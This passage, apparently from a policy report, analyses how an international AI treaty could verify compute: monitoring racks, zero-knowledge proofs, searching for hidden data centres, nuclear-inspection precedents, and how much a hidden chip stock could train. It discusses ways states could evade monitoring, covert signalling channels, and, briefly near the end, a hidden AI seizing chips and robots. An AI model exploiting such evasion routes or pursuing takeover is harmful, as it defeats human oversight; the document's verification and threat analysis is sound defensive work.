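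Moving the drives out of the racks would solve most of both problems. The racks would load approved models from a separate, monitored store, and a wipe would only have to clear working memory. A weekly wipe of 43 minutes would take up 0.4 percent of a rack's time, compared with 14 percent for a weekly wipe of 24 hours. Engineers would still have to deal with the memory in network switches and wipe all connected machines at once so that data couldn't move from one to another.

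### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the data or the model. It would make the auditing room unnecessary, and Cankaya treats it as the replacement for replay if the technique matures.

With current methods, proving a single output token can take a million times as long as generating it. Proving only a random sample of tokens makes this more feasible. An operator that set aside 0.1 percent of its compute could prove one token in every billion, or about one every five seconds at a site that produces 200 million tokens per second. However, a cheating operator could expect to produce about a billion false tokens before being caught. Proofs that cover a long conversation may also take much more compute.

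### Secrecy and mutual distrust

The operator has to let a rival's equipment into a building that holds trade secrets and customers' data, while the verifier has to rely on equipment kept in the operator's building. Each will reasonably suspect the other's chips, because a manufacturer can alter a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

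Cankaya proposes avoiding jointly trusted chips altogether. The gateway's hashes leave through an optical splitter, a piece of fused glass fibre that sends identical light to both parties. The operator has its own copy of the traffic and can recalculate every hash, so it would notice if the verifier's device sent anything else. The operator also relays the signal through its own equipment to remove any message hidden in the timing or the light itself, and a second splitter lets the verifier confirm that the hashes came through unchanged. Both sides need to trust only the splitters and similar parts with no computing logic, which they can examine under a microscope or remove at short notice and take to a laboratory.

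Some information can still leak. If each hash covered one packet with a single token in it, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing around 100 packets together, which gives far too many combinations to try. The verifier's computer could also send one bit of information each time it failed on purpose, so the parties would agree on a maximum number of failures and investigate if either side exceeded it.

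These arrangements should satisfy an operator that worries about customers' data, because the plaintext never leaves the building. Armed forces will be harder to persuade, because even the timing and volume of the hashes show how busy a military site is, and they may consider that secret too.

### Tests and repeat inspection

Before anyone relies on the equipment, the operator and the verifier should run it for several weeks without consequences. They would learn how often honest work causes a mismatch, and they could plant some false records to see whether the auditors find them. Cankaya and colleagues also want specialists in cybersecurity and physical security to attack the design before anyone deploys it.

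After that, inspectors would return at random times to repeat part of the chip count, examine the seals and take some components away for testing. They would also have to keep the monitoring equipment running. To hold the monitored share at 99.5 percent, the average rack could be without working monitoring for no more than 1.8 days a year, including the time inspectors need to arrive and replace a broken part.

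### How long a worldwide retrofit would take

The illustrative stock of 30 million H100-equivalents fills 300,000 racks at 100 per rack. If 1,000 crews each fitted one rack a day, they would finish in 300 working days, or about 14 months. The daily rate is an assumption, and the number of racks depends heavily on the age of the hardware.

| Type of rack | H100-equivalents per rack | Racks in the world | Working days for 1,000 crews |
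|---|---|---|---|
| Modern racks, as in the example | 166 | 181,000 | 181 |
| Round figure | 100 | 300,000 | 300 |
| Average of the example site | 53 | 563,000 | 563 |
| Older racks, as in the example | 32 | 938,000 | 938 |

Older racks take up most of the crews' time because each holds so little compute. At the example site, ten crews would need nearly eight weeks and would spend more than six weeks of that on the H100s. Starting with the modern racks would bring half the site's compute under monitoring in the first six days.

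The crews also couldn't keep up with new construction. If the stock keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, the world will initially add about 1,100 racks' worth of compute every working day, slightly more than the 1,000 crews could equip. After 300 working days, the stock would have tripled. Manufacturers would have to install the equipment in new racks before delivery and leave the crews to retrofit existing ones.

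Labour and downtime are fairly cheap. At illustrative prices, fitting 300,000 racks would cost $1.2 billion in labour if a crew of four, each paid $1,000 a day, fits one rack a day. Switching off every rack for one day would cost another $1.4 billion at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and equipment at 1 percent of the hardware's value would add $9 billion. If reproducible computation takes 5 percent of capacity, it would cost about $26 billion a year at the same rental price, far more than the retrofit. Downtime could cost more than this estimate because switching off one rack can interrupt a training run that uses thousands of others, so operators would probably want crews to fit a whole hall during planned maintenance.

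Governments could avoid the retrofit by putting monitoring devices only in new chips and waiting. The old chips would make up 1 percent of the stock once the stock had grown a hundredfold, which takes 6.6 doublings, or 4.8 years at the current rate. If owners also scrapped the old chips evenly over six years while the total kept growing at the same pace, reaching 1 percent would take about 3.8 years. But the method depends on rapid growth, which an agreement might well slow down. If the stock doubled only every two years, 6.6 doublings would take 13 years, and under a halt on new chips the unfitted share would fall only as old chips wore out.

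Combining the two approaches works much better. In the illustrative distribution of sites, the 1,280 largest hold 95.7 percent of the compute. If crews fitted all of those and every new chip came with devices, the remaining 4.3 percent would fall to 1 percent of the total in about 18 months as the stock grew, without anyone having to retrofit small sites such as hospital server rooms. However, the 1.3 million H100-equivalents in small sites would still exist until their owners scrapped them, and that is more than twice the compute of the hidden project in Plan A's scenario.

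## Searching for hardware that was never declared

Seals, network taps and replay only work in buildings that inspectors know about. Suppose a country declares 100 data centres, and inspectors find every declared chip present and doing permitted work. They would get the same result whether or not the country also had a secret 101st data centre.

A material balance may show that chips are missing, but inspectors still have to find them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rational cheat chooses the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would detect 99 percent of cheating at declared sites but only 20 percent at secret ones, the cheat would build a secret site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that they focus more on controlling known chips than on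 finding hidden ones.

### What each method can find

The sizes in this table assume that nobody has tried hard to hide the site.

| Method | Smallest site it is likely to reveal | Common false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images | About 10,000 H100-equivalents | Factories and ordinary data centres |
| Aircraft | Perhaps somewhat smaller | The same buildings |
| Electricity records | About 10,000 | Smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines |
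| Equipment purchases | About 10,000 | Any large building that needs cooling |
| Financial records | Perhaps 1,000 | Other secret or badly documented spending |
| Intelligence | No fixed minimum | Mistaken or dishonest sources |
| Whistleblowers | Depends on how many people know | Grudges, rumours, hope of a reward |
| Inspections on demand | Any size, at an address someone has already picked | Few, but a site emptied in time looks innocent |

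Satellites can find large sites mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that such a site would fit into about 2,000 square metres, so each square metre would give off about five times as much heat as strong sunlight delivers. Removing that much heat requires cooling towers or very large chillers, which look odd on such a small building. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

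Smaller sites don't stand out in this way. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

Joshua Clymer tested software for recognising data centres, and it found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on this single study. They say intelligence agencies may do better, but they couldn't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government was hiding its sites. Sites below 10 megawatts will also be able to hold more compute each year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6 times each year, so a building that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents could hold about 26,000 on the same power with chips made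 two years later.

Aircraft take sharper pictures from better angles, but the pictures still show only the outside of a building, and a government can close its airspace to the aircraft.

AI data centres tend to use power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops. At 10 megawatts, investigators would have to tell a hidden site apart from several hundred known data centres, many factories, and cryptocurrency mines, of which the United States alone has at least 137. At 100 kilowatts, the site would be one of millions of ordinary commercial customers. Investigators also need the electricity company's cooperation, which they may not get if the government under suspicion owns it. A site with its own generators may not appear in the company's records at all.

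Suppliers' records can help because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. Large cooling towers are economical only at sites above 5 to 10 megawatts, so orders for them point to large sites. Spending is harder to hide in a company than in a government. At an illustrative $30,000 per H100-equivalent, 1,000 of them cost $30 million, which an auditor should notice in most companies' accounts. A defence ministry may have many secret programmes of that size unrelated to AI.

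Intercepted communications are of limited use because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the data centre. Ground sensors can pick up the vibration of fans and compressors, even those underground, but someone has to place the sensors near a building already under suspicion.

### People who know about a secret site

A hidden data centre needs builders, electricians, guards, suppliers and accountants as well as AI engineers. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited with GPT-4, 529 with Llama 3 and 1,254 with Gemini. A secret project could manage with fewer people, especially now that AI systems write much of the code.

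The chance that someone reports an undeclared site depends heavily on the loyalty of the people who know about it. If 300 people know and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 95 percent. If each person's chance is 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to 26 percent. A government that vets its staff and watches their families might lower it further.

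Baker and colleagues therefore want to make reporting routine. Employers would regularly send relevant staff to a building that the verifier controls, and every visit would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. That would work for known AI companies, but a government wouldn't send the staff of a secret site. The visits could still reach suppliers and the staff's former colleagues who had noticed something.

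The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would also offer whistleblowers asylum. An American law set a precedent in 1992 by reserving up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. The draft's notes express more doubt about cash rewards, because a government may see them as payment for betraying it. Rewards also attract false reports, although paying only for confirmed ones would help.

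### Hidden clusters in the six-layer scheme

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which includes some way of dealing with hidden clusters. Three of the layers rely on technology:

- **Security features inside chips.** A chip would refuse to do forbidden work, or would stop working unless it regularly received permission.
- **Network taps.** Taps can't detect a site that nobody has tapped, so this layer adds checks on who holds each chip from the factory to the scrapyard.
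- **Power meters and similar sensors.** These have the same limitation, so this layer adds tamper-proof servers that lock themselves if the owner breaks the rules.

The other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services.

The technical layers could work well for future chips, but they do little about chips already sold. Those chips have no lock, and an owner who is hiding a server won't let engineers fit one. Checks on who holds each chip could begin today, but they would start with the same incomplete sales records that made the search necessary. Finding existing chips would therefore depend mostly on the three of the six layers that rely on people.

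Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, financial audits, suppliers' records and inspections of suspicious sites as supplements rather than layers in this scheme, because a determined state could get around each of them. They may still be worth having, because evading one method can expose the cheat to another. For example, a government that builds somewhere unusual to avoid satellites may need specialist contractors, who could reveal the project.

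### Tracking chips or hunting for buildings

Scher and Thiergart give three reasons for tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. First, distributed training would let a state split 100,000 H100s among 20 sites. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, the same as 5,500 American homes, which is probably too little to attract attention.

The second reason is that a search for data centres would mostly find ones that don't do AI work. When Scher and Thiergart were writing in 2024, more than 80 percent of the electricity that data centres used went to work other than AI. Inspectors would ask to enter banks' and governments' computer rooms and find no AI chips inside. The third reason is the narrow supply chain, since fewer than 20 factories make the chips.

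The first argument has a weakness, because 20 sites also give searchers 20 chances. If each site independently had only a 5 percent chance of being discovered in a year, searchers would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. That discovery might then lead them to the others through shared suppliers or staff.

Tracking also can't find chips that disappeared before it began. In the Epoch AI data that Koopmanschap and Barten use, companies with known names own 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.1 million are in China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the remainder, leaving about a million. This is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, and it is twice the size of the hidden project in Plan A's scenario. Scher and Thiergart recommend both tracking new chips and searching for old ones, which seems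 right.

### The arithmetic of combined checks

Suppose a method has a 50 percent chance of finding a hidden site within a year. Three such methods fail together only if each of them fails:

chance of detection = 1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 87.5 percent

This holds only if the methods are independent, meaning that when one fails, the others are no more likely to fail. Satellite images and electricity records are fairly close to independent, since a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of power. But a large military base could defeat several methods at once, because it already uses a lot of power, keeps outsiders away, and has staff sworn to secrecy.

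The next table shows the effect of such a shared blind spot. Each method still finds half of all hidden sites in a year, but some sites are in places where none of the three works.

| Hidden sites in the blind spot | Found within one year | Found within three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 76% | 80% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the second row, each method has to find 62.5 percent of the sites outside the blind spot to average 50 percent overall. Together, the three methods miss about 5 percent of those sites and every site inside the blind spot. Searching for longer can't raise the share of sites found above 80 percent. Only a different kind of method could, such as a right to enter military bases.

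Searchers also need to find undeclared hardware quickly. War on the Rocks argues that a system which detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model still provides information, but too late to serve as a warning. Suppose three independent methods together have an 87.5 percent chance of finding a site within 12 months. If the chance of finding a still-undetected site is the same each month, they have only a 41 percent chance of finding it within the first three months. Searchers would have more time if they noticed the site while it was still under construction.

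Adding methods also adds false alarms. A country might have 100,000 buildings that use about as much power as a small AI cluster, ten of which contain one. A test that flags 80 percent of the real clusters and 1 percent of the other buildings would produce eight correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If investigators acted only when a second, independent and equally accurate test also flagged a building, they would have about six correct alarms and ten false ones, but they would miss four of the ten clusters instead of two.

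### What nuclear inspectors missed

Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has accepted IAEA inspections of its declared nuclear material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that no country is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the standard inspections. Yet seven countries pursued nuclear weapons while party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran built secret facilities. The inspections seem to have protected declared sites well enough that countries that cheated did so elsewhere.

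- **Iraq** ran part of its secret programme in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited. Intelligence services also missed how far it had got, and the full extent came out only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.
- **Libya** bought enrichment equipment on the black market. American and British intelligence learned about the network, and in 2003 Western governments intercepted a shipment. Libya gave up the programme that December.
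- **Syria** built a reactor in the desert, which Israel bombed in 2007. The IAEA concluded only in 2011 that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.
- **Iran** had two secret enrichment plants. An opposition group exposed the one at Natanz in 2002, and Western leaders revealed the one at Fordow in 2009, after their intelligence services had been watching it.

Routine inspections didn't uncover the main secret facility in any of these cases. Intelligence did better, but it also raised false alarms. In 1999 American officials visited a North Korean site where they suspected an underground reactor, and found empty tunnels. Four years later the United States invaded Iraq, partly because of intelligence about weapons programmes that no longer existed.

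According to Baker, the original system had such a large gap because negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report secret facilities, and that most countries couldn't build a complete secret fuel cycle anyway. They also thought governments would never let inspectors go wherever they liked. The shock of Iraq changed their minds, and in 1997 the IAEA's member states agreed on the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that each country can choose to add.

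Under the protocol, a government also has to report activities such as nuclear research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit any reported site at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples anywhere else in the country, although a government that can't admit them may offer another way to answer their questions. The IAEA still depends on intelligence agencies to suggest where to look.

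Baker found no known major failure of the protocol, but it has rarely been tested. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a nuclear weapon while applying the protocol, though it denies having done so. Inspectors sampled three undeclared Iranian sites, at least some of which other governments had pointed out, and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. In 2025 the IAEA concluded that the sites had belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s, so the discovery came more than 15 years late. The agency is also slow to clear countries. In 2021 it was still checking for undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 countries where the protocol was in force.

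Inspectors would have a harder time identifying a site that once held AI chips than one that once held uranium, because uranium leaves dust that a laboratory can identify decades later and chips leave no such trace. Chips are also much easier to move than a reactor, so 24 hours' notice of an inspection would probably be too long.

The nuclear system improved only after a near-disaster, and then one country at a time. For AI, Baker recommends setting up a limited system early, with powers that governments can extend quickly once they want to.

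### Inspections on demand

A tip or a satellite picture rarely settles whether a site holds undeclared hardware, so someone has to inspect it. Scher and colleagues borrow the "challenge inspection" from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand a visit to any place in another member's territory. In their draft, a suspicious government first questions the other side, which must acknowledge the question within 36 hours. If the answer isn't good enough, the suspicious government can ask the Executive Council to approve an inspection.

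The council's two initial members, the United States and China, could each veto an inspection of their own territory, just as they could block penalties. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. An AI treaty would do better to copy that default. But no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because an accuser who finds nothing looks foolish and can expect a demand to be inspected in return.

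A government can also refuse to let inspectors in. The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council for blocking an investigation, without proving that the country has broken the rules. In practice, according to Baker, the agency seems to do this only when it has fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

A rival could also abuse inspections to look inside military bases or disrupt a competitor's business. American and Russian nuclear treaties limited this with quotas of 10 to 28 inspections a year. A quota makes good screening essential. In the imaginary country with 100,000 buildings, 20 visits a year would cover every building that both tests flagged, but only 2 percent of those that a single test flagged.

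### Who judges the evidence

Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous findings should first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site or organisation more closely, and then demand more intrusive checks than the treaty normally allows. In an emergency, it could ask the country to switch off some or all of its AI data centres. That last step does little about a hidden site, because the verifier can confirm a shutdown only in buildings it knows about.

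If inspectors get into a building and find a large undeclared cluster, the case is fairly simple, since failing to declare it is already a violation. Cases are harder to judge when inspectors never get in, or when they find an empty hall with a great deal of cooling. Under MIRI's draft, the same two-member council decides these cases. As a last resort, the draft would let a state with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project launch strikes before the council had ruled. The council would review the attack afterwards, but if the attacker was one of the two members, it could block a finding against itself.

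War on the Rocks recommends a panel, trusted by both sides, that would test the detection methods in advance and publish how uncertain they are. Politicians would still decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. In the debates over a nuclear test ban, experts knew that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents treated this as proof that the ban couldn't be verified, while supporters stressed how hard the muffling would be, and physics alone couldn't settle the argument. Asking for more certainty can also backfire, because a government that fears spying may share less information.

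Any search would almost certainly miss some chips. A researcher at MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would go unfound, or 0.03 to 1.7 percent of the illustrative world stock, but adds that nobody really knows. The number should shrink as the hidden chips wear out.

The same researcher expects leaders who believed superintelligence would kill everyone to be extremely strict, and to threaten to destroy another country's AI infrastructure if it couldn't prove it had stopped. But an honest government can only open the sites it has, and can't prove there are no others. A standard that strict could therefore lead to an attack on a country that had hidden nothing.

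## What the unaccounted remainder could do

The danger from unfound chips depends on what their holders could do with them, which a coverage percentage doesn't measure. One percent of the illustrative stock is 300,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what the Abilene site held in spring 2026.

### A year of secret training

The size of a training run is the product of four numbers:

training compute = chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

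An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that speed a developer gets in practice, assumed here to be 40 percent, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If one project held all 300,000 H100-equivalents and ran them for a year (about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds), it would get:

300,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP

A project with 0.1 percent of the stock, or 30,000 H100-equivalents, would get a tenth of that. The table shows how long each project would need to match some known training runs.

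| Training run | FLOP | With 300,000 H100-equivalents | With 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 2 days | 19 days |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | 10^26 or less | 10 days or less | 14 weeks or less |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 6 × 10^26 | 8 weeks | 1.6 years |
| A run of 10^28 FLOP | 10^28 | 2.6 years | 26 years |

The Claude figure is the newest and the most worrying. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released this year used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. Some of those models advanced the frontier. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more.

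The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* gives the GPT-4 figure and describes a fictional leading company that trains a model with 10^27 FLOP in late 2025. If Anthropic built most of its 2026 models with 10^26 FLOP or less, reaching the frontier takes less compute than the scenario assumed, which makes any hidden stock of compute more useful.

The 40 percent calculation is cautious. The timetable in MIRI's draft treaty implies that each H100 does 10^15 FLOP per second of useful work, two and a half times as much. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that 27 million H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, which implies more than three times the 40 percent figure per chip. Part of the difference may come from faster 8-bit arithmetic. A hidden project could therefore get between 4 × 10^27 and 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP a year from 1 percent of the stock.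 It couldn't put all of that into one model, because developers also need compute for experiments and failed attempts.

Hidden chips could also run trained models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on models that need little compute. At that upper bound, a proportional share for 1 percent of the compute would be almost 20 million agents. Agents good enough to do AI research would need models that use more compute, so a project could run far fewer of them.

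### One project or a thousand holders

These figures assume that a single project controls the whole remainder. If it is split equally among independent holders, each can do much less.

| Holders | H100-equivalents each | FLOP each per year | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 3.8 × 10^27 | Six times Grok 4 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Two-thirds of Grok 4 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Twice GPT-4 |
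| 1,000 | 300 | 3.8 × 10^24 | A fifth of GPT-4 |

If the remainder were split among a thousand holders, none of them could train a model with enough compute to reach the thresholds governments have set for regulation. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and the American AI Diffusion Rule, since rescinded, used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

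Scattering the chips makes much less difference if they all belong to one project. If the compute penalty for distributed training keeps growing as Epoch's figure for eight sites suggests, a project spread over 512 linked sites would need about 3.4 times as much compute as a single site to get the same result. Its 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP would then be equivalent to 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP at a single site, nearly twice the compute used to train Grok 4.

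A government can also gather chips that are spread among many holders. The chips smuggled into China probably belong to many companies and dealers, but the Chinese government could buy or requisition them. American officials therefore have little reason to be reassured that China's undeclared chips are spread out today.

### How fast algorithms improve

The standard estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Epoch AI researchers, who found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of a little under three each year. Their data stop in 2023.

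Progress may be faster now. In 2026 Anthropic advanced the frontier with models that took at most a sixth as much compute as xAI's Grok 4. That suggests at least a sixfold gain in efficiency in about a year, though xAI may have used its compute less efficiently than Anthropic did.

Prices are a looser indication of algorithmic progress. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology in history. Cheaper chips and competition between companies explain some of that decline, so it doesn't directly measure how fast algorithms are improving.

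### A percentage or a fixed limit

A treaty that promises 99 percent coverage allows more hidden compute every year, because the world's stock keeps growing. Broadcom alone doubled its shipments of TPU compute in one quarter, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The next table assumes that the illustrative stock keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 each year and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The "value" columns show how many H100-equivalents a project would need today to do the same work.

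| Years from now | 1 percent of the stock | Its value today | A fixed 300,000 as a share of the stock | Its value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 1% | 300,000 |
| 1 | 780,000 | 2.3 million | 0.4% | 900,000 |
| 2 | 2.0 million | 18 million | 0.15% | 2.7 million |
| 3 | 5.3 million | 142 million | 0.06% | 8.1 million |

If 1 percent of all new chips keeps going unaccounted for, in a little over two years the hidden 1 percent could do as much as the world's entire stock can today.

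The two right-hand columns show the case where governments control the factories perfectly and no new chips escape. Reported coverage then rises from 99 to 99.94 percent in three years, while the hidden chips become 27 times as useful. Even if a fifth of the original chips failed each year, the 120,000 left after three years would be as useful as 3.2 million chips are today.

The alternative is to work backwards from the training run that a treaty is supposed to prevent. At 40 percent utilisation, these are the smallest stocks that could finish runs of different sizes within a year:

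| Run to prevent | H100-equivalents needed | Share of the illustrative stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 79,000 | 0.26% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 | 0.026% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 790 | 0.003% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 79 | 0.0003% |

Existing rules use fixed numbers like these. The American threshold of roughly 760 H100s for rented compute is close to the figure in the 10^25 row. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s is lower than the figure in any row because MIRI allows two years instead of one and assumes each chip does more computation per hour.

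A fixed limit better addresses what governments fear, since a model doesn't become safer when the rest of the world has more chips. But the limit would have to fall as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a limit of 7,900 H100-equivalents would need to drop to about 900 within two years. The parties would have to agree on each reduction or write a formula into the treaty.

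A fixed limit on unaccounted compute is also much harder to verify. An estimate of the world total that could be off by 5 percent, or 1.5 million H100-equivalents, can't show that fewer than 7,900 are missing. The limit would mainly help searchers decide what size of hidden cluster they must not miss. Satellites are likely to reveal only sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and a site of that size could train a 10^26 FLOP model in under ten months.

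Percentages are still useful for judging the balance of power. If the declared chips run AI systems that can defend against a rogue one, it matters a good deal whether the hidden project has a hundredth or a tenth of their compute. A treaty could reasonably set both a minimum percentage of compute that must be declared and a maximum size for any hidden cluster.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

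The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret Chinese project under Plan A could obtain 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, according to a passage a reader quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*. The group assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently and that China, equally competent, starts diverting chips a year before the deal. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone detects the project later. The hidden project in the scenario has a third of that median, so it isn't a worst case.

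In replies to readers on the forum LessWrong, the plan's team says that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth as much compute as a leading AI company had before the deal. For a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, that implies a leading company with about 15 million. The team gives the project roughly a 10 percent chance of reaching AI that outperforms top human experts, undetected, before 2040. Astral Codex Ten reports a related estimate that a government hiding 1.5 percent of its compute would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI.

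The 10 percent depends on several assumptions besides the amount of compute:

- Governments deliberately hold back algorithmic progress and let AI improve mainly through more chips. A covert project can pick up a leaked algorithm much more easily than a million chips.
- Monitoring at the declared sites stops the project from secretly using the best legal AI systems for its research.
- By 2040, better technology, including lie detectors, has made governments very confident that no secret project exists.
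- The deal starts early enough. In the scenario, governments begin about a year before AI can fully automate coding, and the authors consider covert projects much more worrying if a deal starts after that point.

The timing seems the least reliable of these. AI systems already write much of the code at leading companies, and the deal in the scenario is more than two years away. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges the uncertainty and says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects.

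Chinese AI companies' progress also suggests that a large shortage of compute can delay AI development surprisingly little. 80,000 Hours reports that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, even though China has much less compute. But Chinese companies had American help and could learn from the leading companies' advances, while a covert project trying to exceed the treaty's ceiling on capabilities would have no leader to copy.

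The AI Futures Project concludes that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile, because the chance of success is below 10 percent. A reader of its blog raises the fair objection that China might want to slow America down anyway, so it could sign the deal, run a covert project and gain from the slowdown even if the project failed. The AI Futures Project also estimates a roughly 50 percent chance that the deal will dissolve or seriously degrade by the time a covert project could succeed. If that happened, a government with hidden chips would have a head start in any race that followed.

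### Whether modest hardware could be enough

All of these estimates would be far too low if someone found a much more efficient way to build AI. One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's release of Plan A, argues that researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman even on modest hardware. The reader wants governments to restrict the spread of AI research, as the United States has long done with military radar and nuclear weapons. Plan A does nearly the opposite by making research public.

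The human brain is the usual evidence that such an algorithm could exist. A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* uses an estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain, about the peak speed of one H100. At that rate, a person's brain does about 10^24 FLOP in the first 30 years of life, and a project with 300,000 H100-equivalents could do the same in under two and a half hours. But estimates for the brain differ by factors of thousands, and nobody knows how to write a program that learns as efficiently. *Additional research for Plan A* takes the long record of failed attempts at brain-like designs as a sign that writing one is very hard.

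Another participant in the discussion replies that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. This can mean that researchers need a lot of compute to discover an improvement, or that the improvement only helps large models. Either would limit the threat from small clusters. If 90 percent of each year's gain (measured in orders of magnitude) disappeared on small hardware, a threefold annual gain would shrink to about 12 percent.

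But a project with 300,000 H100-equivalents could repeat a 10^26 training run in ten days, so it could use nearly every improvement that companies have made at that scale. Under Plan A, it could also read about new improvements without running the experiments behind them. backslashN raises this worry about Anthropic's figure. Plan A treats public research as safe because governments would be monitoring every cluster big enough to exploit it, but the necessary size may already be too small for governments to monitor. The reply about scale is much more convincing for a cluster of 16 chips than for 1 percent of the world's stock.

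MIRI proposes setting the limits far below anything known to be dangerous. Its draft caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of what GPT-4 used, and also restricts research into more efficient algorithms. Because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI would need, a wide margin gives governments time if the amount turns out to be lower than they thought. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match today's 10^26 FLOP runs after a little over four years, so the margin lasts only if the research restrictions work.

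Restricting research also has drawbacks. An AI Futures Project author replies that restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge how risky AI is. Another commenter points out that if only American and Chinese officials learned of a very efficient algorithm, each government could secretly run it on hidden chips.

### Hidden chips during a shutdown

Hidden chips matter more under a halt than under Plan A. Under Plan A, a hidden project with 1 percent of all AI compute competes with legal developers who have 99 times as much and keep improving their models up to the agreed ceiling. Under a halt, the declared chips do no frontier work, so the hidden project only has to improve on the models that existed when the halt began.

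In the AI Futures Project discussion, a Plan A author replies to a reader who proposes destroying chip factories and much of the existing hardware. The author argues that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs wouldn't gain much of an advantage under Plan A, but might in a world that had given up advanced computing. If negotiations over restarting AI lasted until 2040, the project could by then have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient and be a few years from automating AI research. A year's work by 100,000 H100s would then be equivalent to 10^28 to 10^29 FLOP at today's efficiency.

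The reader answers that governments frightened enough to destroy their own chip industries might not want a covert project, and puts the chance that spies would uncover one at over 70 percent. The reader adds that the machines would wear out within about five years, with no factories to make replacements. Even a very capable AI would then have to build robots and weapons almost from nothing, which other countries would probably notice. Under Plan A, by contrast, it could try to take over a huge supply of chips and robots that already existed.

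Wear would limit how long a secret project could last but wouldn't prevent one. If 100,000 H100s failed evenly over five years, they would still perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP before the last one stopped, enough for some 30 runs of 10^26 FLOP. The point about robots seems stronger, because it concerns what a hidden AI could do once it existed. Governments that chose a halt would still need to find much smaller clusters than governments that chose Plan A, and to find them before a secret project had years to improve its algorithms.
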